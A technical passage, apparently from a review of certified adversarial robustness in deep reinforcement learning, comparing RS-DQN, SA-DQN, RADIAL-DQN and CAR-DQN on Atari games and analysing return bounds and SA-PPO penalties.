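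The source code shows how to read the command. In `scheduling.py`, a linear schedule takes a start value, an end value, a duration and a delay, so the command, like the text, describes a rise over 3.5 million frames after a delay of 500,000. In `goals.py`, the function that mixes the two losses gives the robust loss the scheduled weight and the ordinary loss the remainder, which means the student finishes training with the two weighted equally. Most of the training recipes in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* also stop at 0.5, so the command is probably what the researchers ran and the sentence in the text is probably a mistake. Anyone who reimplemented the method from the text would put twice as much final weight on the bounds, and would likely get a student that is easier to certify but plays worse.

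The command also uses inclusion sampling, which places a smaller box at random inside the full ball instead of growing a ball around a fixed centre. Halfway through the schedule, at frame 2.25 million, the box has a radius of half a brightness step, and each pixel of its centre is shifted at random by up to half a step. The box reaches full size, with no shift, only at the end. Early on, the method amounts to training on screens with random noise, and it gradually becomes training on bounds.

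Inclusion sampling can make a large difference. *A Provable Defense* reports that an 18-layer image classifier trained with an ordinary growing box had only 10.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. With inclusion sampling, the same network reached 28.5 percent, and the verifier certified 20.5 percent. An Atari network is much shallower, so Fischer and colleagues may not have needed inclusion sampling.

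### Results on five Atari games

Fischer and colleagues compared the DiffAI-trained student with an ordinary DQN over 15 games each. They averaged the certified radius over the student's observations and measured it in steps of pixel brightness. For the ordinary DQN, the radius was about zero in every game.

| Game | Score, DQN | Score, RS-DQN | Change in score | Mean certified radius, RS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
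| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | −2% | 2.03 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | −6% | 1.38 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 154 | −31% | 1.37 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | −45% | 1.23 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | −15.1 points | 1.08 |

These certificates hold for networks that take 28,224 numbers as input, and in Freeway and Boxing they reduce performance by almost nothing. Freeway may be an easy test, though, because the player walks a chicken across a busy road and pressing "up" is right most of the time. A student can play well without reacting much to the screen.

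The ordinary DQN's radius of zero reflects loose bounds as well as real fragility, so the table doesn't show how much harder the student is to attack.

It is possible to work out how little an average radius above 1 guarantees about one-step changes. Let $m$ be the average radius, $M$ the largest radius at any frame, and $p$ the share of frames with a radius of at least 1. Those frames contribute at most $M$ each to the average and the others less than 1, so

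$$m \leq pM + (1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \geq \frac{m-1}{M-1}$$

If the largest radius were 5 steps, the share of frames certified at 1/255 could be anywhere from about 2 to 100 percent for the Pong average, and from about 26 to 100 percent for the Freeway average. A larger maximum would lower the bottom of each range. The averages are even harder to interpret because brightness changes in whole steps, so a radius of 1.9 rules out no more changes than a radius of 1.0. An action certification rate at 1/255 would have shown the share directly, but Fischer and colleagues did not report one.

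Even the average is uncertain for Road Runner, because the paper's main results give 1.23 steps while a more detailed table gives 0.00438 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 1.12 steps.

### The loss in Pong

Pong is among the easiest Atari games for a DQN, but the detailed table gives the student's score as only 5.13 ± 14.01. If the second number is the standard deviation over the 15 games, the student must have lost some of them, because scores between 0 and 21 that average 5.1 cannot have a standard deviation above 10. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from roughly −3 to 13, so it is unclear whether this agent wins more points than it loses in the long run. The whole interval is far below the DQN's 20.2.

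The other version of RS-DQN, which trains the student on attacked screens instead of DiffAI bounds, averaged 19.73 in Pong, even though an attacker was also altering its observations during training. The DiffAI student's poor play therefore does not come from copying a Q-network. The adversarially trained student also outscored the DiffAI-trained one in Bank Heist (239 to 154) and Road Runner (12,107 to 5,167). The likely cause is the demand for tight interval bounds, which also makes image classifiers much less accurate. In Pong, the right paddle move depends on a few pixels of ball position, and a network trained to be insensitive to its input may lose that precision.

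Part of the loss could also come from feedback, because a student that plays badly fills the replay buffer with lost points, and the Q-network then learns less about how to win. Scoring each network separately at the end of the DiffAI run would show whether the Q-network had deteriorated too.

### A stable copy of an imperfect teacher

The student's certified action may still differ from the Q-network's, and the Q-network may be wrong. Even if its estimates are perfect, the Q-network can be the wrong teacher for a student that copies it imperfectly.

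Suppose an agent must choose between a safe route worth 8 and a narrow one worth 10 if its next action is exactly right and −5 otherwise. The Q-network's target assumes the best next action, so it values the narrow route at 10 and labels it as correct. But if certified training has left the student unable to tell the two follow-up situations apart, so that it gets the next action wrong half the time, the narrow route is worth only $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 2.5$ to the student. The student would do better on the safe route, but the labels will still favor the narrow one, however much experience the Q-network collects. A teacher that estimated the value of the student's own future play would avoid this, but would again tie the Q-network to the student's weaknesses.

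Using only the top action as a label also discards how much the choice matters. As the Q-network's estimates fluctuate, the label for one stored screen can switch between two of Pong's duplicate actions. If the student gives the first a lead of $d$ and each is the label half the time, its average loss on that pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{d})$$

This is smallest at $d = 0$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss thus drives the student to a tie, which no verifier can certify at any radius. Ties between duplicate actions don't harm play, but they lower the average certified radius, which may therefore understate the agent's robustness in games with such actions.

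One remedy would be to have the student match probabilities derived from all the Q-values, so that near-equal actions get near-equal labels. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) found in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that subtle differences in how a policy is distilled can often drastically change both performance and the objective being optimized. The RS-DQN results therefore cover only one form of copying, and a better form might lose less.

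### The wrong figures in later comparisons

Later papers usually report a single row of scores for RS-DQN, taken from the version without DiffAI. For example, Zhang and colleagues' 2020 table lists Pong scores of 19.73 without an attack and 18.13 with one. Both come from the adversarially trained student that also faced attacks during training. The following table compares the quoted scores with those of the student trained for certification.

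| Game | Quoted score, no attack | Quoted score, attacked | DiffAI-trained student, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.73 | 18.13 | 5.1 |
| Freeway | 32.93 | 32.53 | 32.5 |
| Bank Heist | 238.66 | 190.67 | 154 |
| Road Runner | 12,106.67 | 5,753.33 | 5,167 |

The certified agent scored 5.1 in Pong in 2019, but a reader who knows RS-DQN as a method for provable robustness could easily conclude from such a row that it scored almost 20. The row also leaves out the certified radii, which unfairly makes RS-DQN look purely empirical. Its scores under attack are not comparable with the others in that table, because RS-DQN faced an attack with four gradient steps and the other agents faced one with ten. Zhang and colleagues state this difference.

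They attribute their higher scores to learning the agent directly "rather than using two-step imitation learning". This description of RS-DQN is misleading, because its student and Q-network learn together and the student gathers the experience for both.

The explanation is also doubtful. In Bank Heist, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored 1,308 without any defence, while Fischer and colleagues' scored 222. Imitation cannot explain this almost sixfold gap between undefended agents, which must come from the underlying training, such as the number of frames or the version of the DQN algorithm. Fischer and colleagues' adversarially trained student scored 239, slightly more than their ordinary DQN, so the Bank Heist comparison provides no evidence that learning from a teacher lowers the score.

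## Training the Q-network itself on certified bounds

Fischer and colleagues applied the robust loss to a separate student network so that the loss could not distort the Q-network's values. Three later methods omit the student and train the Q-network itself on sound bounds. They differ mainly in how they limit the distortion.

Researchers have tested all three on the same four Atari games (Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner), using $\varepsilon = 1/255$ for both training and attacks. The agents are dueling Double DQNs that choose an action every fourth frame. Each receives one 84 by 84 screen as input rather than four, which reduces the input from 28,224 numbers to 7,056 but means it does not show which way a ball is moving.

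### SA-DQN: a penalty on the guaranteed lead

Zhang and colleagues derived their 2020 method, SA-DQN ("state-adversarial DQN"), from their previously described limit on how much return an adversary can take away by changing the policy's action probabilities. A DQN gives its greedy action a probability of 1, so an adversary either leaves the probabilities unchanged or shifts all of the probability to another action. The only way to reduce the change is to keep the greedy action the same.

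For each stored observation $s$, the program finds the greedy action $a^*$. For every other action $a$ it computes $u_a(s)$, the upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)$ that the action-stability check also uses. The training loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{TD}} + w\,\max\Big\{\max_{a \neq a^*} u_a(s),\; -c\Big\}$$

Here $L_{\text{TD}}$ is the ordinary loss on the gap between the output and its target, and $w$ is a weight between 0.005 and 0.02. The constant $c$ is the guaranteed lead that the penalty is meant to produce, and Oikarinen and colleagues give its value as 1.

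For the three-action network at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, intervals gave $u_B = -1.3$ and $u_C = -0.85$. The larger bound, $u_C$, is still above −1, so the penalty pushes it down even though the action is already certified. Once $u_C$ falls below −1, the penalty is flat and has no further effect. A loss of this shape is called a hinge loss. The cross-entropy loss in DiffAI never becomes flat and keeps decreasing as the lead grows.

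The hinge limits the distortion but does not remove it. If two actions are truly worth 10.0 and 9.9, no network can guarantee a lead of 1 and also output both values correctly. The error can also build up across states. For a rough estimate, suppose $w = 0.01$, each output can move freely, and the penalty is active in every state. The ordinary loss, which is half the squared error when errors are small, balances the penalty when the top value is 0.01 above its target. But the target includes the next state's inflated value, discounted by 0.99, so the total error $b$ satisfies $b = 0.01 + 0.99b$, which gives $b = 1$. Oikarinen and colleagues compared an SA-DQN agent's values with the discounted rewards it received during an episode of Freeway and found that the values were consistently too high.

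Zhang and colleagues train for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raise $\varepsilon$ to 1/255 over the next 4 million, and hold it there for the last 500,000. They use interval bounds plus one backward substitution because they consider plain intervals too inaccurate for stable training. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried plain intervals with this loss, the Pong agent still scored 21, but the Bank Heist agent scored 0 with or without an attack. A trivial solution would explain this, since the penalty is as small as possible for any network that ranks the same action first by at least $c$ on every screen.

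The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results over 50 episodes for two versions of SA-DQN. One uses sound bounds, and the other replaces them with the most harmful input that projected gradient descent (PGD) finds.

| Game | Bounds: score | Bounds: score under attack | Bounds: actions certified | PGD: score | PGD: score under attack | PGD: actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
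| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Bank Heist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| Road Runner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |

Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 50 did not hurt the agents trained with bounds.

Freeway shows a cost. An ordinary DQN averaged 34.0 crossings, while the certified agent made exactly 30 in every episode.

The Road Runner rate in the table is not settled. Oikarinen and colleagues measured 60.2 percent for SA-DQN, but a 2025 comparison by another group reports 81.9 percent. The scores in all three sets of tests are similar. Differences in the verifier or the particular trained network might account for the gap.

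### Robust under attack, with nothing proved

The PGD-trained Pong agent, mentioned earlier, withstood every attack tried but had no certificates. Its scores are identical to those of the fully certified agent, so one cannot tell from scores alone which agent is certified. As with Fischer and colleagues' PGD-trained student, nothing in its training tightened the bounds.

Loose bounds may explain most of the zeros, but probably not all of them. In the other three games, the PGD-trained agents lost between a fifth and two fifths of their score under attack, so some of the missing certificates reflected real weaknesses. In later tests, the PGD-trained Pong agent's score collapsed when the attack radius tripled, while the agent trained with bounds still won every point.

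An agent can survive such an attack without robust training. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method, without a defence. Under PGD at 1/255, their Pong agent kept its score of 21, and their Bank Heist agent's score fell only from 1,109 to 1,102.5. They suggest two reasons. The A3C network contains max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so filter out many small changes. A3C also trains with more randomness, so the agent learns to recover from an occasional wrong action.

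### RADIAL-DQN: weighting overlap by the value gap

Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL (from "robust adversarial loss") to avoid SA-DQN's fixed margin. Let $a$ be the action the agent took at a stored observation and $y$ any other action. The gap between their values is

$$D_y = \max(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$$

Interval bounds give a lower limit $\underline Q(s,a)$ and an upper limit $\overline Q(s,y)$ over the ball. The adversarial loss adds up, over all other actions,

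$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_y D_y \cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline Q(s,y) - \underline Q(s,a) + 0.5\,D_y\big)$$

and the total is $\kappa L_{\text{TD}} + (1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}$ with $\kappa = 0.8$.

The second factor is zero when the radii of the two intervals add up to no more than half the gap between their centres, which means the intervals are at least half that gap apart. In the three-action network at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A and B have radii of 0.6 and 0.4 and a gap of 1.5. Their radii add up to 1.0, which exceeds 0.75 by 0.25, so B contributes $1.5 \times 0.25 = 0.375$. C contributes $1.75 \times 0.425 \approx 0.74$. The loss is therefore about 1.12, even though neither B's interval nor C's overlaps A's.

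The required separation is a fraction of the gap, so accurate values with tight bounds can always satisfy it. SA-DQN uses a constant margin, which accurate values cannot satisfy when the true gap is below 1.

The first factor keeps the loss small when two actions have nearly equal values. Suppose two actions are worth 10.0 and 9.9 and each interval has a radius of 0.3. The intervals overlap by 0.5, and the loss is $0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.055$. If the values are instead 10 and 7, with radii of 1.75, the overlap is again 0.5, but the loss is $3 \times 2.0 = 6$, about a hundred times as much. An attacker who makes the agent choose the worse action reduces the value it gets by 0.1 in the first case and by 3 in the second, so most of the training effort goes to pairs where a switch would do more damage.

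Training treats $D_y$ as a constant. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by making all its Q-values equal instead of narrowing the intervals.

For a dueling network, the program bounds only the advantage branch and uses the ordinary output for the state value, as Fischer and colleagues did with their student network. It starts from the ordinary DQNs that Zhang and colleagues released, which had trained for 6 million steps, and trains them for another 4.5 million.

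In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, RADIAL-DQN certified 89.4 percent of actions in Pong, 99.8 percent in Freeway, 98.1 percent in Bank Heist and 99.4 percent in Road Runner. Under attacks of size 1/255, it did about as well in all four games as it did without an attack, scoring 21 in Pong and 33.35 in Freeway. The Freeway score recovered most of the four crossings that SA-DQN had lost.

Pong is the only game where RADIAL certified clearly fewer actions than SA-DQN. The weighting in RADIAL's loss may be the reason, since it barely penalizes overlap between Pong's duplicate actions. SA-DQN is trained to produce a lead of 1 even between two actions that move the paddle identically. Its 100 percent certification rate means that its network ranked one duplicate above the other throughout every perturbation ball, a false distinction that helps certification. The lower rate did not visibly hurt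 RADIAL's agent, which kept its perfect score even at larger radii, where SA-DQN's agent did not.

The loss is zero when the stored action was chosen at random and the network ranks it lowest, so Oikarinen and colleagues tried adding a matching term for that case. The Road Runner score without an attack fell from 44,495 to 34,905, perhaps because the extra separation makes wrong values harder to correct. In a separate experiment, they replaced plain intervals with the tighter bounds that SA-DQN uses. The Freeway score rose slightly, from 33.2 to 34.0, but the Road Runner score fell to 35,240. As with image classifiers, training with tighter bounds did not reliably produce better networks.

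### When the ordinary optimal policy is also the robust one

Both methods add a weighted robustness term to the ordinary loss, treating performance and robustness as competing goals. The two goals do compete in the three-state environment described earlier, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that such cases are rare and that a single goal is enough in most tasks.

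Their argument starts from a consistency assumption. Let $Q^*$ be the exact Q-function of the best possible policy. The assumption is that every observation in the ball around $s$ has the same best action as $s$ itself:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } \hat s \in B(s)$$

Their theorem states that, under this assumption, the policy that is optimal without an attacker is also optimal against the strongest attacker. An agent that knows $Q^*$ exactly takes a best action for the true state whatever the attacker shows it, so it earns as much as it would without an attack, and no policy can earn more than that under attack. The three-state environment violates the assumption because the attacker can show $S_2$ in place of $S_1$, and the two states have different best actions.

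If $Q^*$ is continuous, the best action can change between two observations only if two actions tie somewhere between them. Li and colleagues use this to prove that the assumption fails only within $\varepsilon$ of a tie or of a point where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate that these exceptions fill a volume of roughly $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, which would make them negligible.

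The boundary between two regions with different best actions is normally a surface, not the isolated points this estimate assumes, and in high dimensions a thin layer around a surface can fill much of the space. Suppose the best action depends on whether a sum of 7,056 pixels, half of them subtracted, is above or below zero. Changing every pixel by 1/255 can move the sum by $7056/255 \approx 27.7$. Over random images, the sum has a standard deviation of about 24.2, so roughly 75 percent of random images are close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it.

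The better defence of the assumption is that a game produces very few of the possible pictures, whereas a random image could be any of them. The assumption causes trouble only if one altered picture could have come from two real screens that call for different actions. At a radius of 1/255, those screens could differ by at most two brightness steps in any pixel. Such a pair seems unlikely in Pong, since moving the ball changes some pixels by much more. The assumption is less convincing for larger radii or for sensors with continuous readings.

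*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may show the agent only observations that have the same best action as the true state. The theorem then holds without any assumption about the environment. But a real attacker need not respect the restriction, and it remains unclear how often this matters.

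If the argument is right, certification need not reduce reward, and SA-DQN loses four crossings in Freeway because of a flaw in its method. RADIAL's score of 33.2 in the same game supports this.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Ordinary DQNs are also trained to approximate $Q^*$, yet tiny changes to their observations make them fail. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that reduces the average error over the observations the network meets. A network can have a tiny average error and still be wrong somewhere near every observation.

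For example, say the observation is a number between 0 and 1, and going right is always worth 1 more than going left. The network's Q-values are correct except in spikes 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.01 apart, where its value for "right" is 2 too low. The spikes cover 1 percent of the range, so the average error for "right" is only 0.02, and without an attacker the agent goes the wrong way 1 percent of the time. But every observation is within 0.005 of a spike, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ can always make the agent go left.

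A limit on the largest error rules this out. If neither value is ever wrong by 0.5 or more, "right" always stays ahead. Li and colleagues prove, for a particular environment, that attacks can succeed almost everywhere even when the average error (or the average of any fixed power of the error) is small, whereas a small maximum error confines successful attacks to a narrow region around the true boundary. The theorem shows that vulnerable networks with small average error exist, but not that training usually produces them.

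Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so the largest error has to be controlled indirectly. The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for $Q(s,a)$. If it is at most $\delta$ everywhere, the values themselves are wrong by at most

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing that no value is off by 0.5 or more requires a Bellman error below 0.005 for every state and action. Training on a sample of experience cannot establish such a bound. The theory is therefore a reason to target the worst errors, but proofs about particular actions still have to come from a verifier.

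### The CAR-DQN loss

Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN (for "consistent adversarial robust"), tries to reduce the largest Bellman error over the ball. The target at an altered observation $\hat s$ is unavailable, because the game continues from the true state $s$. The program therefore uses the target from $s$:

$$e_i = \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \Big| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_i', a';\theta^-) - Q(\hat s, a_i;\theta) \Big|$$

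Interval bounds make it easy to limit the maximum. Suppose the target is 10.9 and $Q(\hat s, a_i)$ lies between 9.8 and 11.5. The lower end is 1.1 from the target and the upper end is 0.6 from it, so $e_i$ is at most 1.1. Training pulls both ends toward the target, so exaggerating the difference between two actions does not lower the loss. In practice, a smoothed version replaces the absolute value. PGD can estimate the maximum instead, but again without producing certificates.

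In theory, the loss should be the largest $e_i$ over all states and actions. Using only the largest error in each batch of stored steps would waste the other steps, so CAR-DQN averages the errors, weighting step $i$ in proportion to $e^{\,e_i/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73. The loss is 1.55, between the plain average of 0.87 and the maximum of 2.0.

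Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to test this choice. The table shows their results with interval bounds. Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the largest error in the batch, and $\lambda = \infty$ gives a plain average.

| Game | Score under attack, $\lambda = 0$ | Certified | Score under attack, $\lambda = 1$ | Certified | Score under attack, $\lambda = \infty$ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
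| Pong | 21.0 | 97.2% | 21.0 | 98.5% | 20.7 | 98.0% |
| Freeway | 31.5 | 96.6% | 33.2 | 98.1% | 30.9 | 96.7% |
| Bank Heist | 1,289 | 98.0% | 1,357 | 96.9% | 1,316 | 97.9% |
| Road Runner | 24,540 | 0.7% | 48,230 | 94.7% | 36,760 | 94.0% |

The version closest to the theory, $\lambda = 0$, did worst in Road Runner, where it certified almost nothing. The plain average certified 94 to 98 percent of actions in every game. Most of the certifiability therefore comes from taking the worst case within each ball, which every form of certified training does. Giving extra weight to the worst states mainly improves the scores.

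Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with ordinary average-error training as evidence that the maximum over states is necessary. The ordinary agents collapsed under attack, and a verifier certified none of their actions. But ordinary training also omits the worst case over the ball, so the comparison cannot show that the maximum matters.

The averaged version closely resembles a loss that Oikarinen and colleagues had tried and rejected. That loss also used the ends of the interval to bound the squared error for the action taken, and it added a term that tightened the intervals of the other actions. In Pong it scored only 9.9 without an attack. In Freeway it certified 100 percent of actions but scored 21.75 with or without an attack, which suggests an agent that hardly reacts to the traffic. The extra term may have caused these low scores, since it penalizes wide intervals even for actions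 that are far from being chosen.

### The three methods side by side

The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues tests all three methods under the same conditions. Every agent was trained with sound bounds, and every score in the table was measured under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

| Game | SA-DQN | Certified | RADIAL-DQN | Certified | CAR-DQN | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 100% | 21.0 | 89.8% | 21.0 | 98.6% |
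| Freeway | 30.0 | 100% | 33.3 | 99.8% | 33.2 | 98.1% |
| Bank Heist | 1,232 | 99.1% | 1,342 | 98.2% | 1,348 | 97.4% |
| Road Runner | 44,960 | 81.9% | 45,990 | 99.4% | 49,456 | 76.0% |

Ordinary DQNs scored −21, 0, 22 and 0 under the same attack. All three methods prevent almost all of that damage, and the remaining differences in score are small except for SA-DQN in Freeway and CAR-DQN in Road Runner.

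Higher scores do not go with higher certification rates. In Road Runner, CAR-DQN has the best score and the lowest rate. That rate also varies between agents trained the same way. The agent in the earlier table used the same method and settings, and its rate was 94.7 percent, almost 19 points higher. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so a ranking based on one agent per game is weak evidence. When trained with PGD instead of bounds, CAR-DQN still scored 43,286 in Road Runner under attack, but the verifier certified none of its actions.

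CAR-DQN also scored higher in Road Runner without an attack (49,398) than the ordinary DQN it started from (41,492). But CAR-DQN had trained for another 4.5 million steps, so this comparison alone doesn't show that robust training avoids lowering the score without an attack. The agent that Li and colleagues trained on the ordinary average error is probably a fairer comparison, and it scored 43,795, still below CAR-DQN.

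Scores with and without an attack may not agree outside these games. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a simulated hopping robot trained with a version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty had a return of 3,518 without an attack and 1,286 under the strongest of six attacks. Some of the six were learned adversaries that nobody ran against the Atari agents in the table.

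### Training cost

On one graphics card, Zhang and colleagues took about 15 hours to train an ordinary DQN, 40 hours to train SA-DQN with PGD and 50 hours to train SA-DQN with sound bounds. On different hardware, Oikarinen and colleagues measured 35 hours for SA-DQN and 17 for RADIAL-DQN, including the initial ordinary training. Li and colleagues started every method from the same trained DQN and timed only the next 4.5 million steps, which took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN and 14 for CAR-DQN.

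Much of the reduction in computation comes from using plain intervals without a backward substitution. SA-DQN could not omit the backward substitution in Bank Heist, where plain intervals reduced its score to zero.

### Newer work on the same games

Later research has mostly studied other kinds of guarantees or attacks. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) again uses imitation, with experiments on Freeway, Pong and Bank Heist. It trains a reference network to convergence, freezes it, then trains a copy to imitate it while enlarging the certified radius. Its certificates concern expected return for agents trained with random noise, so they cannot be compared with action certification rates. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks agents in all four games with images from a generative model, and uses PGD at 1/255 only as a baseline.

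In November 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* introduced another way to train Q-networks against altered observations. Its experiments do not include Atari games or comparisons with SA-DQN or CAR-DQN.

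## Bounds for policy networks with continuous or random actions

For a continuous action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the certificate gives a lower and an upper limit for each component of the action, valid for every input in the perturbation ball. A verifier cannot prove that the action stays the same, because almost any change to the observation shifts it slightly. For DDPG, the limits apply to the action itself, and for PPO they apply to the mean of the Gaussian distribution over actions.

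Suppose the two hidden neurons of the earlier three-action network determine a single torque instead:

$$\mu = 0.4\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

At the observation $(1, 0.5)$, the torque is 0.35. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the earlier intervals for $h_1$ (1.3 to 1.7) and $h_2$ (0.3 to 0.7) bound the torque between 0.17 and 0.53. Both neurons are positive throughout the ball, so linear relaxation is exact and gives $\mu = -0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.45.

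A verifier can always produce a box, but the box may be too wide to be useful. Zhang and colleagues scaled every action to run from −1 to 1, so a box of width 2 rules out nothing. The boxes for their ordinary DDPG agents were usually close to that width, even with the tight CROWN bounds. For agents trained with their penalty, the limit on how far the action could move was a few times smaller on all five tasks, even though they computed it with plain intervals.

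### From a changed policy to lost return

A box limits the action but not the reward. To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an altered observation changes the policy by the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The distance ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a policy can go left or right, and it goes left with probability 0.7 on the true observation and 0.6 on the altered one. The distance is then 0.1, so the attack may change the agent's action as rarely as one time in ten.

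Their inequality, mentioned earlier as a limit on what an adversary can take away, is

$$V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s) \;\leq\; \alpha \,\max_{s'} \max_{\hat s \in B(s')} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s'), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack, $\tilde V_\pi$ is the value under the worst adversary, and $R_{max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The 2020 paper gives the constant as

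$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{max}$$

This constant is slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term of the proof. They also replaced the maximum over all states with an average over the states that the agent visits:

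$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \;\leq\; \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi^{wc}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return from the start of an episode, and $\pi^{wc}$ is $\pi$ as it behaves under the worst-case adversary. The average is over the states the agent visits when nobody attacks it, with step $t$ of an episode weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so early steps count most.

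The corrected constant contains two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first arises because every return lies between $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, so changing a single action can reduce the return by at most $2R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second comes from adding up these losses with discounting, since the attacker can change an action at every step.

A cliff-walking example shows that the original constant is too small. The agent earns 1 per step on the path and −1 per step forever once it falls, starting with the step on which it falls. Without an attack it never falls, but an attacker can make it fall with probability $p$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is $200p/(0.01 + 0.99p)$. For $p = 0.00001$, the loss is 0.1998, which exceeds the original bound of 0.1980 but is within the corrected bound of 0.2000.

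### The inequality at a discount factor of 0.99

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the original constant is $19{,}802\,R_{max}$ and the corrected one is $20{,}000\,R_{max}$, so the error makes little practical difference. The size of the constant matters much more. Returns lie between $-100\,R_{max}$ and $100\,R_{max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $200\,R_{max}$, and the inequality is informative only if the policy changes by less than 0.01. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss is $100\,R_{max}$ and the threshold falls to 0.005.

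The cliff example shows that this is only partly because the inequality is loose. At $p = 0.01$ the inequality allows the full loss of 200, and the agent loses 100.5. The agent would lose less in most tasks, but an inequality that depends only on the largest reward and the discount factor must also hold for the cliff.

For a greedy policy, such as a DQN's, the distance at any state is 1 if the attacker can change the action there and 0 otherwise. The maximum form therefore limits the agent's loss to 0 if the attacker cannot change the action in any state, and to $20{,}000\,R_{max}$ if the attacker can change it in even one state, whether or not the agent ever reaches that state.

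In the average form, the distance becomes the discounted share of steps at which the attacker can change the action. In a deterministic game, a single changeable action at step $t$ adds $200\gamma^t R_{max}$ to the limit, which is the most the agent could lose from that step on. This amount is $200\,R_{max}$ at the first step and falls to about $73\,R_{max}$ at step 100 and $10\,R_{max}$ at step 300.

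Apart from the weighting, the fraction of actions left uncertified is an upper limit on this share. The RADIAL-DQN agent in Freeway had 99.8 percent of its actions certified. If the other 0.2 percent were spread evenly over the episode, the inequality would limit the loss to $0.002 \times 20{,}000 = 40$ points, since each crossing is worth 1 point. The agent scores only about 33 points per episode, so even this certification rate gives a vacuous limit on return.

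### The SA-PPO and SA-DDPG penalties

The inequality is more useful for guiding training. Zhang and colleagues used it to justify a penalty on how much the policy can change within the perturbation ball, and called the resulting methods SA-PPO and SA-DDPG.

Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so SA-PPO replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects them:

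$$D_{TV} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}}$$

The PPO agent's Gaussian has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the observation, so an attacker can move only the mean $\mu$. In that case the divergence is half the squared movement of the mean, measured in standard deviations. The penalty adds up its largest value over the ball around each state in the recorded experience:

$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

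Training minimizes the ordinary PPO loss plus this penalty times a weight $\kappa$. A box around the mean makes the maximum easy to bound. If component $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and its mean lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the divergence at that state is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\max\{(l_i - \mu_i)^2,\; (u_i - \mu_i)^2\}}{\sigma_i^2}$$

In the torque example, let the standard deviation be 0.5. The interval box allows the mean to move by 0.18, so the divergence is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.18/0.5)^2 \approx 0.065$, and the total variation distance is at most 0.18. The exact linear box allows the mean to move by 0.10, so the distance is at most 0.10. Both distance bounds are far above the threshold of 0.01. This type of bound falls below the threshold only if the mean moves by less than 2 percent of a standard deviation, which is 0.01 in this example.

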